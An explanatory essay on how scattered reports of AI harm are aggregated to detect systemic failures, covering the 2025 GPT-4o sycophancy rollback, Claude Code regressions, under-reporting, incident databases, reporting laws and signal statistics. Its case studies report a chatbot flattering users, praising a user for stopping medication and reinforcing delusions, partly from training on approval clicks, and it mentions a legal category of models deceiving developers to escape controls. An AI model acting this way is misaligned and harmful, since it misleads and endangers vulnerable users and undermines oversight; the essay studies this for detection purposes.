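# How scattered reports of AI harm are combined to detect systemic failures

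## What makes a failure systemic

A systemic failure is a fault in a system's design, training or operation that produces similar harms across many users. A person injured by a product or computer system knows only about their own case, so they cannot tell whether the system failed once or is failing in the same way for thousands of other people. To find out, public agencies, courts and researchers gather accounts of harm, look for patterns, hold trials for a few of the resulting lawsuits and test whether a common cause explains the patterns. Most experience with these methods comes from medicines, transport and industrial products. People are now applying them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which one company can change within a day for hundreds of millions of users.

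### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Complaints started almost at once, and users posted screenshots in which the chatbot praised whatever they had typed. In one case described in Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, ChatGPT congratulated a user on stopping their medication. In another, it praised a user who claimed to have diverted a trolley to save a toaster at the expense of several animals. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists a case in which the model, after an hour of conversation, was insisting that the user was a divine messenger. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that the model fits its answers to what the user wants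 to hear.

Any one of these posts proved little, because a chatbot's answers vary from one conversation to the next and a screenshot may leave out what the user typed earlier. Some posters were also deliberately provoking the model to see how far it would go, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. But people compared their experiences on Reddit, according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025). The comparison was informative because people who used ChatGPT for unrelated purposes had begun describing the same behaviour in the same few days, just after OpenAI changed the model for everyone. Dai and colleagues conjecture that likes and reposts on Twitter (now X) served as a rough tally, showing that the problem was widespread and that most people considered it a problem.

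By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had reached the same view. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. The episode lasted around five days from first release to rollback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's tests of the update before release, most of which had good results. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, showed nothing alarming. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured it. The company gave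 more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

Those reactions were a poor check on this fault. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to weaken the training signal that kept sycophancy down. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company also used those clicks to judge A/B tests, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in them.

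*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives an account less favorable to OpenAI. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had identified the problem as sycophancy and opened an internal discussion channel about it before the release. In OpenAI's own account, testers felt only a vague unease. In both accounts, staff raised a concern and OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers.

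### One error, a cluster, a common cause

An isolated error is a single bad result that was not caused by a lasting fault that would produce the same result for other people. A cluster is a group of similar errors whose cause nobody has yet established. It becomes a systemic failure once there is good evidence that a fault in the system produces the errors. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting (AIR), a standing mechanism that would collect people's reports about one system, combine them into an evaluation and tie the result to action. They write that one bad experience need not imply a problem with the system, but many similar ones suggest that there may be one.

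It is easy to go wrong between the cluster and the cause. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had become less capable. The complaints looked like evidence of one broad decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three separate changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering.
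- On 26 March it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. The software should have deleted the model's earlier reasoning once, and instead deleted it at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it was doing what it was doing.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which turned out to lower scores on one evaluation by 3%.

Each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic's staff at first had trouble telling the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback, and they could not reproduce the problems in their own use and tests. The reports came from three systemic failures in under seven weeks, so anyone looking for a single cause would not have found one, and might have concluded that users were imagining things. Only the first two failures overlapped, because Anthropic reversed the first on 7 April and fixed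 the second on 10 April, before it introduced the third. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes an earlier case at the same company, in August and early September 2025, which also involved three faults.

The opposite mistake is to remove one cause and assume that the whole cluster has gone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in April, which dated from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been receiving odd emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, Nolan (2025) had already attributed the change to a series of updates. The New York Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations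 with ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died.

Dai and colleagues compare the April complaints with Reddit threads from about the same time in which people described "spiritual delusions" that had built up over weeks of use. The late-April update could not fully explain these delusions, and the threads led to no comparable public reversal, partly because the company had no single change to undo. Dai and colleagues suspect that the form of the stories also mattered, because readers see a long account of one person's breakdown as that person's misfortune. The April fault was about as easy to detect as a systemic failure can be, because it was sudden, affected nearly everyone, and was funny enough to share. A fault that slowly harms a small group is harder to detect.

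### Why a count needs exposure

Suppose system A has harmed 50 of its 10,000 users, and system B has harmed 200 of its 10 million. B has four times as many victims and would probably get more press, but A has harmed 1 user in 200 and B has harmed 1 in 50,000, so A's rate of harm is 250 times as high. Calculating these rates requires knowing each system's exposure, which is how much people use it. Exposure is measured here in users, but it can also be measured in conversations or miles.

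Real comparisons are less reliable than this, because investigators usually have a count of reports, not of harms. A report is one person's or organisation's account of a harm they connect with a system. An incident is a harmful event as a database records it, and it may rest on one report or on many. If all 50 of A's victims reported what happened but only one in a hundred of B's did, B's 200 reports would represent 20,000 harms. B's true rate would then be 0.2%, and the gap between the two systems would shrink from 250-fold to 2.5-fold. The willingness to report can also change over time. A rise in reports caused by publicity or lawyers' advertising, without any increase in harm, is called stimulated reporting.

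The choice of denominator also matters, because a rate per user lumps someone who asks for a recipe once a week together with someone who talks to the model all night. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that in the study of toxic substances, a dose combines the magnitude of exposure with its duration. Something similar probably holds for chatbots. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may also use chatbots more, so this does not settle whether heavy use causes worse outcomes.

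Even a good rate needs a baseline for comparison. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a statistical sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate doesn't show how many of them would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT. Finding that out would require the rate among similar people who don't use it.

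OpenAI could make this estimate because it holds the conversations. Statisticians want a representative sample, a set of cases whose relevant features match those of the whole group within a known error. The newspaper's 50 or so cases are not representative, since reporters went looking for crises. They show that crises occurred during use, but not how often. Outsiders usually can't measure the rate either. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit posts which found that accounts of using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship appeared to grow substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but nobody could say how common such use was without data from the company. Such a pattern may still be a signal, meaning evidence strong enough to justify an investigation but which does not yet prove a cause.

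### The legal terms

People who sue over an injury have to fit what happened into categories that lawyers developed for physical goods. Product liability law makes commercial sellers answer for harm from defective products. The American Law Institute, which summarizes the law in its Restatements, sorts defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate instructions or warnings, also called failure to warn. Lumen Learning's *What Is Tort Law?* illustrates a design defect with 2.6 million insulated cups whose lids shrank when hot, so that the drink could spill. Its example of a manufacturing defect is a panel that Tesla attached with the wrong adhesive on more than 46,000 Cybertrucks.

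Systemic failures overlap a good deal with what the law calls design defects, but the two are not the same. The Cybertruck panel, for example, was a manufacturing defect repeated tens of thousands of times. A design claim also takes more than a pattern of injuries. The law article *Restatement Third, Torts* notes that under the Restatement most plaintiffs must show that a safer, reasonable alternative design was available at the time of sale, a requirement that CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* describes as controversial. A company that can restore last month's model has an alternative, but whether it is safer is a separate question, as the GPT-4o rollback showed. Nor does an injury alone establish a defect. Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who crashes into a bicycle shop in a car that has nothing wrong with it.

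People with similar injuries can sue through a class action or a mass tort. In a class action, a few representatives litigate for everyone, and the outcome binds class members who never appear in court. The *USA National Report* (2020) dates this arrangement in the United States to the mid-19th century. A mass tort consists of many individual injury claims against the same defendants over the same product or conduct. Quimbee's *Mass Tort Action* stresses that the plaintiffs remain individual litigants, each with their own compensation. Some mass torts follow a single accident, but a report published by the U.S. Courts concentrates on products sold for a substantial period, usually more than a year, because difficult cases tend to involve such products.

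In a coordinated proceeding, one judge oversees the shared preparation of separate lawsuits. Federal courts do this through multidistrict litigation (MDL), which holds more than 400,000 active claims, according to the Rhode Center's *Multidistrict Litigation*. California courts use a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP). In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge approved one for twelve suits against OpenAI.

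No court can try thousands of cases one by one, so the judge and the parties may hold a bellwether trial, an early trial of one case that helps them estimate what the other claims are worth. Stanford Law School's *Bellwether Trials* calls these "test cases", but it is useful to reserve that term for a case that someone chooses or brings to settle a legal question or change a practice that affects many people. Bellwether trials often lead to a settlement, an agreement that ends a claim without a verdict, usually for money. A settlement can end thousands of claims without establishing what caused the harm.

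Courts distinguish general causation, which is whether a product can cause this kind of harm at all, from specific causation, which is whether it caused this person's harm. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) uses the example of smoking. In the 1950s Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. This was an association, meaning that two things occur together more often than expected by chance, and it contributed to the later conclusion that smoking causes the disease. It did not identify which smokers would have developed lung cancer anyway. Green and colleagues consider that question beyond the limits of epidemiology, although courts have developed rules for using group studies as evidence about individuals.

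### From an injury to a finding

Information can be lost or distorted at each step between one injury and a finding of systemic failure. The injured person must first notice the harm and connect it with the system, which someone with delusions may be unable to do. They or their family must then report it, and people who report may differ from those who do not. Whoever receives the reports has to merge duplicates, compare the total with the level of exposure and decide whether there is a signal. If two faults are present, they may detect only one or neither. Lawsuits filter the cases further, because lawyers choose clients and publicity attracts more claimants. *Improving Our Understanding of Mass Claims* (Hensler, 2021) uses the term "elasticity" for the capacity of mass torts to draw in a much larger share of exposed people than ordinary injury suits do. The parties and the judge pick a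 handful of claims to try, and each side wants its strongest cases to go first. Negotiators then apply those few results to everyone else, whose injuries may be milder, more severe or different in kind. Someone must also prove that the system can cause such harm and that it harmed each person, often with data that only the defendant holds.

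## How harms become reports, and which go missing

Most harms never lead to a report, and some reports blame a system for harm it did not cause. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980), William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described three steps by which an injury becomes a dispute. People recognise that something has harmed them (naming), hold someone else responsible (blaming), and ask that person or organisation for a remedy (claiming). Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation, for example, long took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Their lung disease became grounds for compensation only after they began to see it as a problem.

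To report a harm, a person also has to know where to send the report and think it worth the trouble. AI systems can make every step harder. When an algorithm rejects a loan application, the applicant can't see that it accepted similar applicants from other postcodes, and may not even know that an algorithm was involved. People may also believe an operator who denies that there is a wider problem, as the British Post Office did when it told sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble with its Horizon accounting software. A person who suspects the system could write to the company, a regulator, a lawyer or a public database, but probably knows of only one or two of these options. Reporting may then mean handing over months of private conversation, with little prospect of a reply.

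To report a harm, a person must notice it, connect it with the AI system, know where to report it and bother to do so. If half of the remaining people drop out at each of these four steps, only about 6% of harmed people report.

### What a count of reports contains

The number of reports that a system can be expected to draw is:

**expected reports = (exposure × harm rate × chance of reporting) + mistaken reports**

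The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, and the chance of reporting is the share of those harms that somebody reports. Mistaken reports are reports of harms that the system did not cause. The formula applies only if whoever keeps the count has already merged duplicate reports.

Suppose a banking chatbot and a companion chatbot each have 1 million users. The banking chatbot harms 1 user in 10,000, mostly by sending money to the wrong account. Customers notice the missing money and can report it with the app's complaint button. The companion chatbot harms 1 user in 1,000 by slowly drawing lonely people away from their friends, and few of these users see this as harm.

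| | Banking chatbot | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (users) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harms | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of reporting | 40% | 2% |
| Correct reports | 40 | 20 |
| Mistaken reports | 20 | 5 |
| Total reports | 60 | 25 |

The banking chatbot is ten times safer but draws more than twice as many reports. Dividing by exposure does not correct this, because both systems have the same number of users. Suppose a newspaper then runs a long article about the companion chatbot, and the chance that a harm is reported rises from 2% to 10%. The next count will be at least 105 reports, about four times as many as before, even though the chatbot has harmed no more people than before.

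A single count of reports depends on four unknowns. Company records might supply the exposure. The chance that a harm gets reported is harder to estimate, because researchers have to find harms another way, such as by interviewing a random sample of users, and then check how many of those harms had been reported. This has been done many times for medicines.

### Under-reporting and stimulated reporting of drug harms

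Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in when they suspect that a medicine has caused harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with a fuller count. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was only a little lower, at 85%, in 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

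Report counts can't be compared directly between kinds of harm, because some kinds go unreported far more often than others. *The Reporting Sensitivities of Two Passive Surveillance Systems for Vaccine Adverse Events* (Steven Rosenthal and Robert Chen, 1995) estimated what share of known vaccine reactions reached the American reporting system, VAERS, and found 72% for polio caused by the oral polio vaccine but less than 1% for rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Paralysis is severe and unusual, and doctors already knew that the oral vaccine could cause it, whereas rashes are mild and have many causes. Reporting rates probably vary at least as much for AI harms, which range from sudden deaths to slightly unfair credit scores.

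Publicity can quickly change how likely people are to report a harm. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed the tablets' inactive ingredients and appearance but not the active ingredient. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie, 2009) found that the country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous 30 years. It received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, a roughly 2,000-fold rise in the yearly rate. Regions with the most intense press coverage produced the most reports. The patients may well have had the symptoms they described, and a few may have needed a different dose, but most of the increase was stimulated reporting.

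Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Derrick Stobaugh, Parakkal Deepak and Eli Ehrenpreis (2013) studied reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that linked isotretinoin, an acne drug, with inflammatory bowel disease. Lawyers filed 1,944 of the 2,214 such reports from 2003 to 2011, or 88%, compared with 3.6% of reports for all drugs together. The number of reports therefore depended mainly on how many clients the lawyers had found, though these figures do not settle whether isotretinoin causes the disease.

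But not every rise in reports after a warning should be dismissed. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Keith Hoffman and colleagues (2014) compared reporting before and after FDA safety alerts for 100 drugs, then repeated the comparison around a sham date on which nothing had happened. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham dates. Television news and law firms' advertising presumably reach more patients than an official notice does, so analysts need to check case by case whether publicity has inflated a count, ideally with a comparison like the sham dates.

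### Public databases of AI incidents

No comparable studies of under-reporting exist for AI, and most of the public record comes from news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. A chatbot's shocking answer to an English-speaking customer passes easily, but the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may fail nearly every filter. The lender may also replace the model before anyone describes the pattern.

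The AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the two dominant databases, accepts submissions from the public, mostly news articles, and human editors group them into incidents. By 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions and held 1,460 incidents. Of those submissions, 84% (4,932) came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors told the editors that they submit articles they happen to come across, so a change in what they read could be mistaken for a change in AI risk.

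The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is largely automatic. It takes clusters of news articles about the same event, and a language model sorts the events into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked it. It processes articles in four-day windows, so it may record a death once when it happens and again when the family sues a year later. It also counts general articles about a type of harm as incidents.

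Both databases can show that a type of harm exists, and they often preserve useful detail, but they are much less useful for finding a fault in a particular product. Dai and colleagues point out that the entries are separate news events involving any AI system at all, so people can do little more than count them by category and severity. Many entries do not describe a malfunction. In one, police in New Orleans used facial recognition software that the city had banned, and the harm came from the decision to use it.

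The databases can also generate publicity. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. An AIID blog post called fraud with deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, audio or video of people) "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The "study" was an informal roundup of news stories, and the Guardian article could prompt more stories and submissions.

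### Complaints and company forms

People can also go directly to a regulator. Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. The authority must take complaints into account in its monitoring. Under the 2026 amendments, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a complaint can also lead the EU's AI Office to use its powers before it opens a formal investigation. But the complainant has to suspect a breach of the law, and many users who have had a bad experience will not know whether the law was broken.

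A reporting form inside the product reaches more people, and it can attach the conversation and the model version, which news stories usually lack. But the company controls both the reports and the totals. Dai and colleagues found that bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, usually handle each report separately without looking for patterns across them. They also knew of no public mechanism in mainstream use that combines individuals' reports about AI systems.

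### What the law requires companies to report

Laws in the European Union, California and New York make companies responsible for reporting, so in principle a report no longer depends on the injured person.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | In practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
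| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

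SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the amendments kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which applies to Article 73. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that define them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Until then, Article 73 covers few or no systems. The Act also required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but a draft did not appear until that September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

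A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The "blaming" step is therefore up to the company. A provider that sincerely believes its system played no part in a suicide may conclude that it has no serious incident to report.

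Because a provider can alter an AI system quickly, the article forbids changes that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's cause until the provider has informed the authorities. Providers may also send an incomplete first report and finish it later, which should make them less tempted to wait until they are certain.

Providers normally report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, but the amendments send some reports to the AI Office instead. Osborne Clarke's text shows that these will usually come from companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, and from providers of high-risk systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. This should make it easier to connect similar incidents in different countries. But Mengesha and colleagues object that the Act does not require anyone to combine the reports collected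 under it or share them with the public.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover far fewer events. SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident:

- death or injury following unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or their theft or alteration;
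- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

The statute adds a fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls and in doing so shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. One person's breakdown after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify under any of the four. A thousand such breakdowns probably wouldn't either, unless someone could show that they formed a single incident.

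Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts them from the public. The attorney general or the office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they must first consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). From 2027 the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries, but without names or exposure figures, outsiders won't be able to work out any company's rate of incidents.

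New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act closer to California's law. They replace the original test, which was based on computing costs, with a threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review. The 72-hour deadline comes from CIO Dive's report on the governor's December announcement. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, which members of the public will also be able to file.

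On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, which promises cooperation on shared alerts. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) counted six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI appear on both lists. The declaration calls rapid alert systems essential, but its signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". It sets no deadline for an alert and does not specify who would receive one. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign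 Macron's Paris Call*. The alerts would also do little for ordinary users, because they concern incidents that are already serious or could lead to serious harm, while most systemic failures start as scattered minor complaints.

### Separating harm from use and publicity

Because reports are so patchy, researchers have started to borrow methods from public health, where officials often have to judge an epidemic from incomplete case counts. In two 2026 papers, overlapping groups of researchers try to work out whether reported AI incidents are rising because systems are becoming more harmful, because more people are using them or because the press is paying more attention.

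Mengesha and colleagues begin by fixing the question, because a vague one lets the analyst count different things in different years. Each question specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods and compares their growth. If harm grows faster than exposure, the harm rate is rising. The combinations give four labels:

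- *escalating*: the harm rate is rising, and exposure is rising or steady;
- *mitigating*: exposure is rising, but the harm rate is falling or steady;
- *concentrating*: exposure is falling, but the harm rate is rising or steady;
- *receding*: the harm rate is falling, and exposure is falling or steady.

When experts cannot agree on an estimate to within a factor of 100, the method calls for making no estimate and treating the question as unclassifiable.

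Their main example is conversations in which people in the United States talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations in 2024 and 2025 the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No public source has the answer, so they made their own estimate. They used figures on ChatGPT's users and its share of web traffic to estimate that the number of Americans who use a chatbot each week grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all chatbots, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

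To estimate harm, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures on how often its models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations of this kind. They put the share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total harm rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%. The trend is labelled *mitigating*, even though there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the label does not show how much harm there is, and that readers should always look at the estimates behind it.

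The news databases produced very different results. A search of the OECD monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AIID, the count of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Both raw counts mostly reflected how much people were writing about the subject, but someone who relied on either would have concluded that chatbots had become far more dangerous.

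The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is less certain than it looks because it depends almost entirely on OpenAI's scores for its own models, which the estimate extends to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI scored conversations chosen for being challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The estimate also applies the 0.15% figure, which dates from October 2025, to both years. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots during that time, exposure more than tripled. In a simulation, the probabilities were 59% for *mitigating*, 32% for *unclassifiable* and 10% for *escalating*. These percentages are hard to interpret because the simulation treated harm and exposure as independent, even though the researchers had calculated one from the other.

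The method also does not directly correct for publicity. Mengesha and colleagues correctly argue that a stable bias cancels out when the analyst compares two periods. If reporters miss 95% of cases every year, the reports still show the trend. Stimulated reporting changes that percentage, so its effect does not cancel out. Comparing whole years also hides short episodes such as the five days of the GPT-4o update. The method works poorly for deliberate misuse because attackers do not announce their failed attempts, and it could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

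Abraham and colleagues try to correct incident counts for publicity. They first adjust the AIID's monthly counts statistically for the delay between an event and its report. They then divide the counts by a measure of exposure and, for deepfakes, remove the part of the pattern that follows Google searches for the word "deepfake". Based on the level and direction of the adjusted counts, fixed rules assign each type of incident to one of six phases each month: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic (persistently common) and unmitigated, endemic but mitigated, or rare and mitigated.

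Self-driving cars are a rare case in which the procedure can be tested against better data. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their mileage every year. The AIID had 75 incidents for July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of months. Abraham and colleagues compared the two records from January 2019 onwards and found almost no relationship. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.20. The two records gave the same phase in 15% of months, against 10% expected by chance. (The paper counts 85 months in a period that lasted 74, so the exact percentages may be off.) Of the five abrupt changes in the number of collisions in the mandatory data, two also appeared in the AIID's news data.

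This is the best available evidence on how well AI news databases track events, and it is discouraging. Self-driving cars should be an easy case, because crashes are visible and reporters are keen to cover them. Some disagreement between the two records was inevitable, since the DMV counts minor bumps in one state and the AIID includes events elsewhere. Still, if a database can't track crashes, it is unlikely to track less visible harms such as delusions or unfair loan decisions.

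The paper also reports that incidents per million miles fell between December 2020 and November 2024 while the raw count stayed flat, and concludes that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing danger. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so a trend of this size would often appear by chance even if the rate had not changed. The data therefore do not show that the cars became either safer or more dangerous.

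For deepfakes there was no official record to check against. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and estimated exposure from the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs. Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The jump still appeared under different model settings. Its meaning is less clear, because stars measure programmers' interest and not how many fakes people make. Searches for "deepfake" also rise when there are more deepfakes, so adjusting for them may remove some of the real increase. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023. They also describe deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated, although under their own six-phase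 rules deepfakes count as endemic and mitigated. They chose the more pessimistic label because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level.

They conclude that neither their procedure nor any similar one can determine risk by itself, and they propose that panels of experts declare the phases, using the statistics as one input. To show that this could work, they read the AIID's self-driving reports and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. No independent panel repeated the exercise. Their reading assumed that companies seldom make their cars less safe, so it could show when the fleets grew and shrank but would have missed a software fault that made every car more dangerous.

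## Finding a pattern in incoming reports

An agency that collects reports about many products has to choose which to investigate, usually without knowing how many people use each one. Drug regulators do without usage figures by checking whether one harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug, compared with reports about other drugs. This method, called disproportionality analysis, would work the same way for AI systems.

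Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports about many chatbots, 200 of them about system A, and some of the reports mention dangerous medical advice:

| | Dangerous medical advice | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other systems | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |

The harm appears in 10% of the reports about A and in about 1% of the reports about the other systems. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which is about 9.8.

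Evans, Waller and Davis developed this measure in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001), using the United Kingdom's database of suspected drug reactions. They counted a drug-reaction pair as a signal if it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which rules out most patterns that chance alone would produce. System A passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 126. Among 15 newly marketed drugs, the method found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the patient's disease, and 17% needed further evaluation. Rediscovering so many known reactions is reassuring, but reviewers had to sort through about six signals for each one worth pursuing.

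### Why the ratio does not measure risk

A PRR of 9.8 does not mean that A is 9.8 times as dangerous. Suppose A has 10 million users and all the other systems together also have 10 million. A's users sent 20 reports of dangerous advice and the other systems' users sent 100, so A drew only a fifth as many such reports per user. Its PRR is high because its users report little else.

The ratio can also change while the harm stays the same. If A's developer fixes a billing error that had caused 100 of A's other complaints, the share of A's reports that concern dangerous advice rises from 10% to 20%, and the ratio doubles. If publicity about a rival chatbot instead adds 900 reports of dangerous advice to the original table, A's ratio falls from 9.8 to about 1.1 and the signal disappears.

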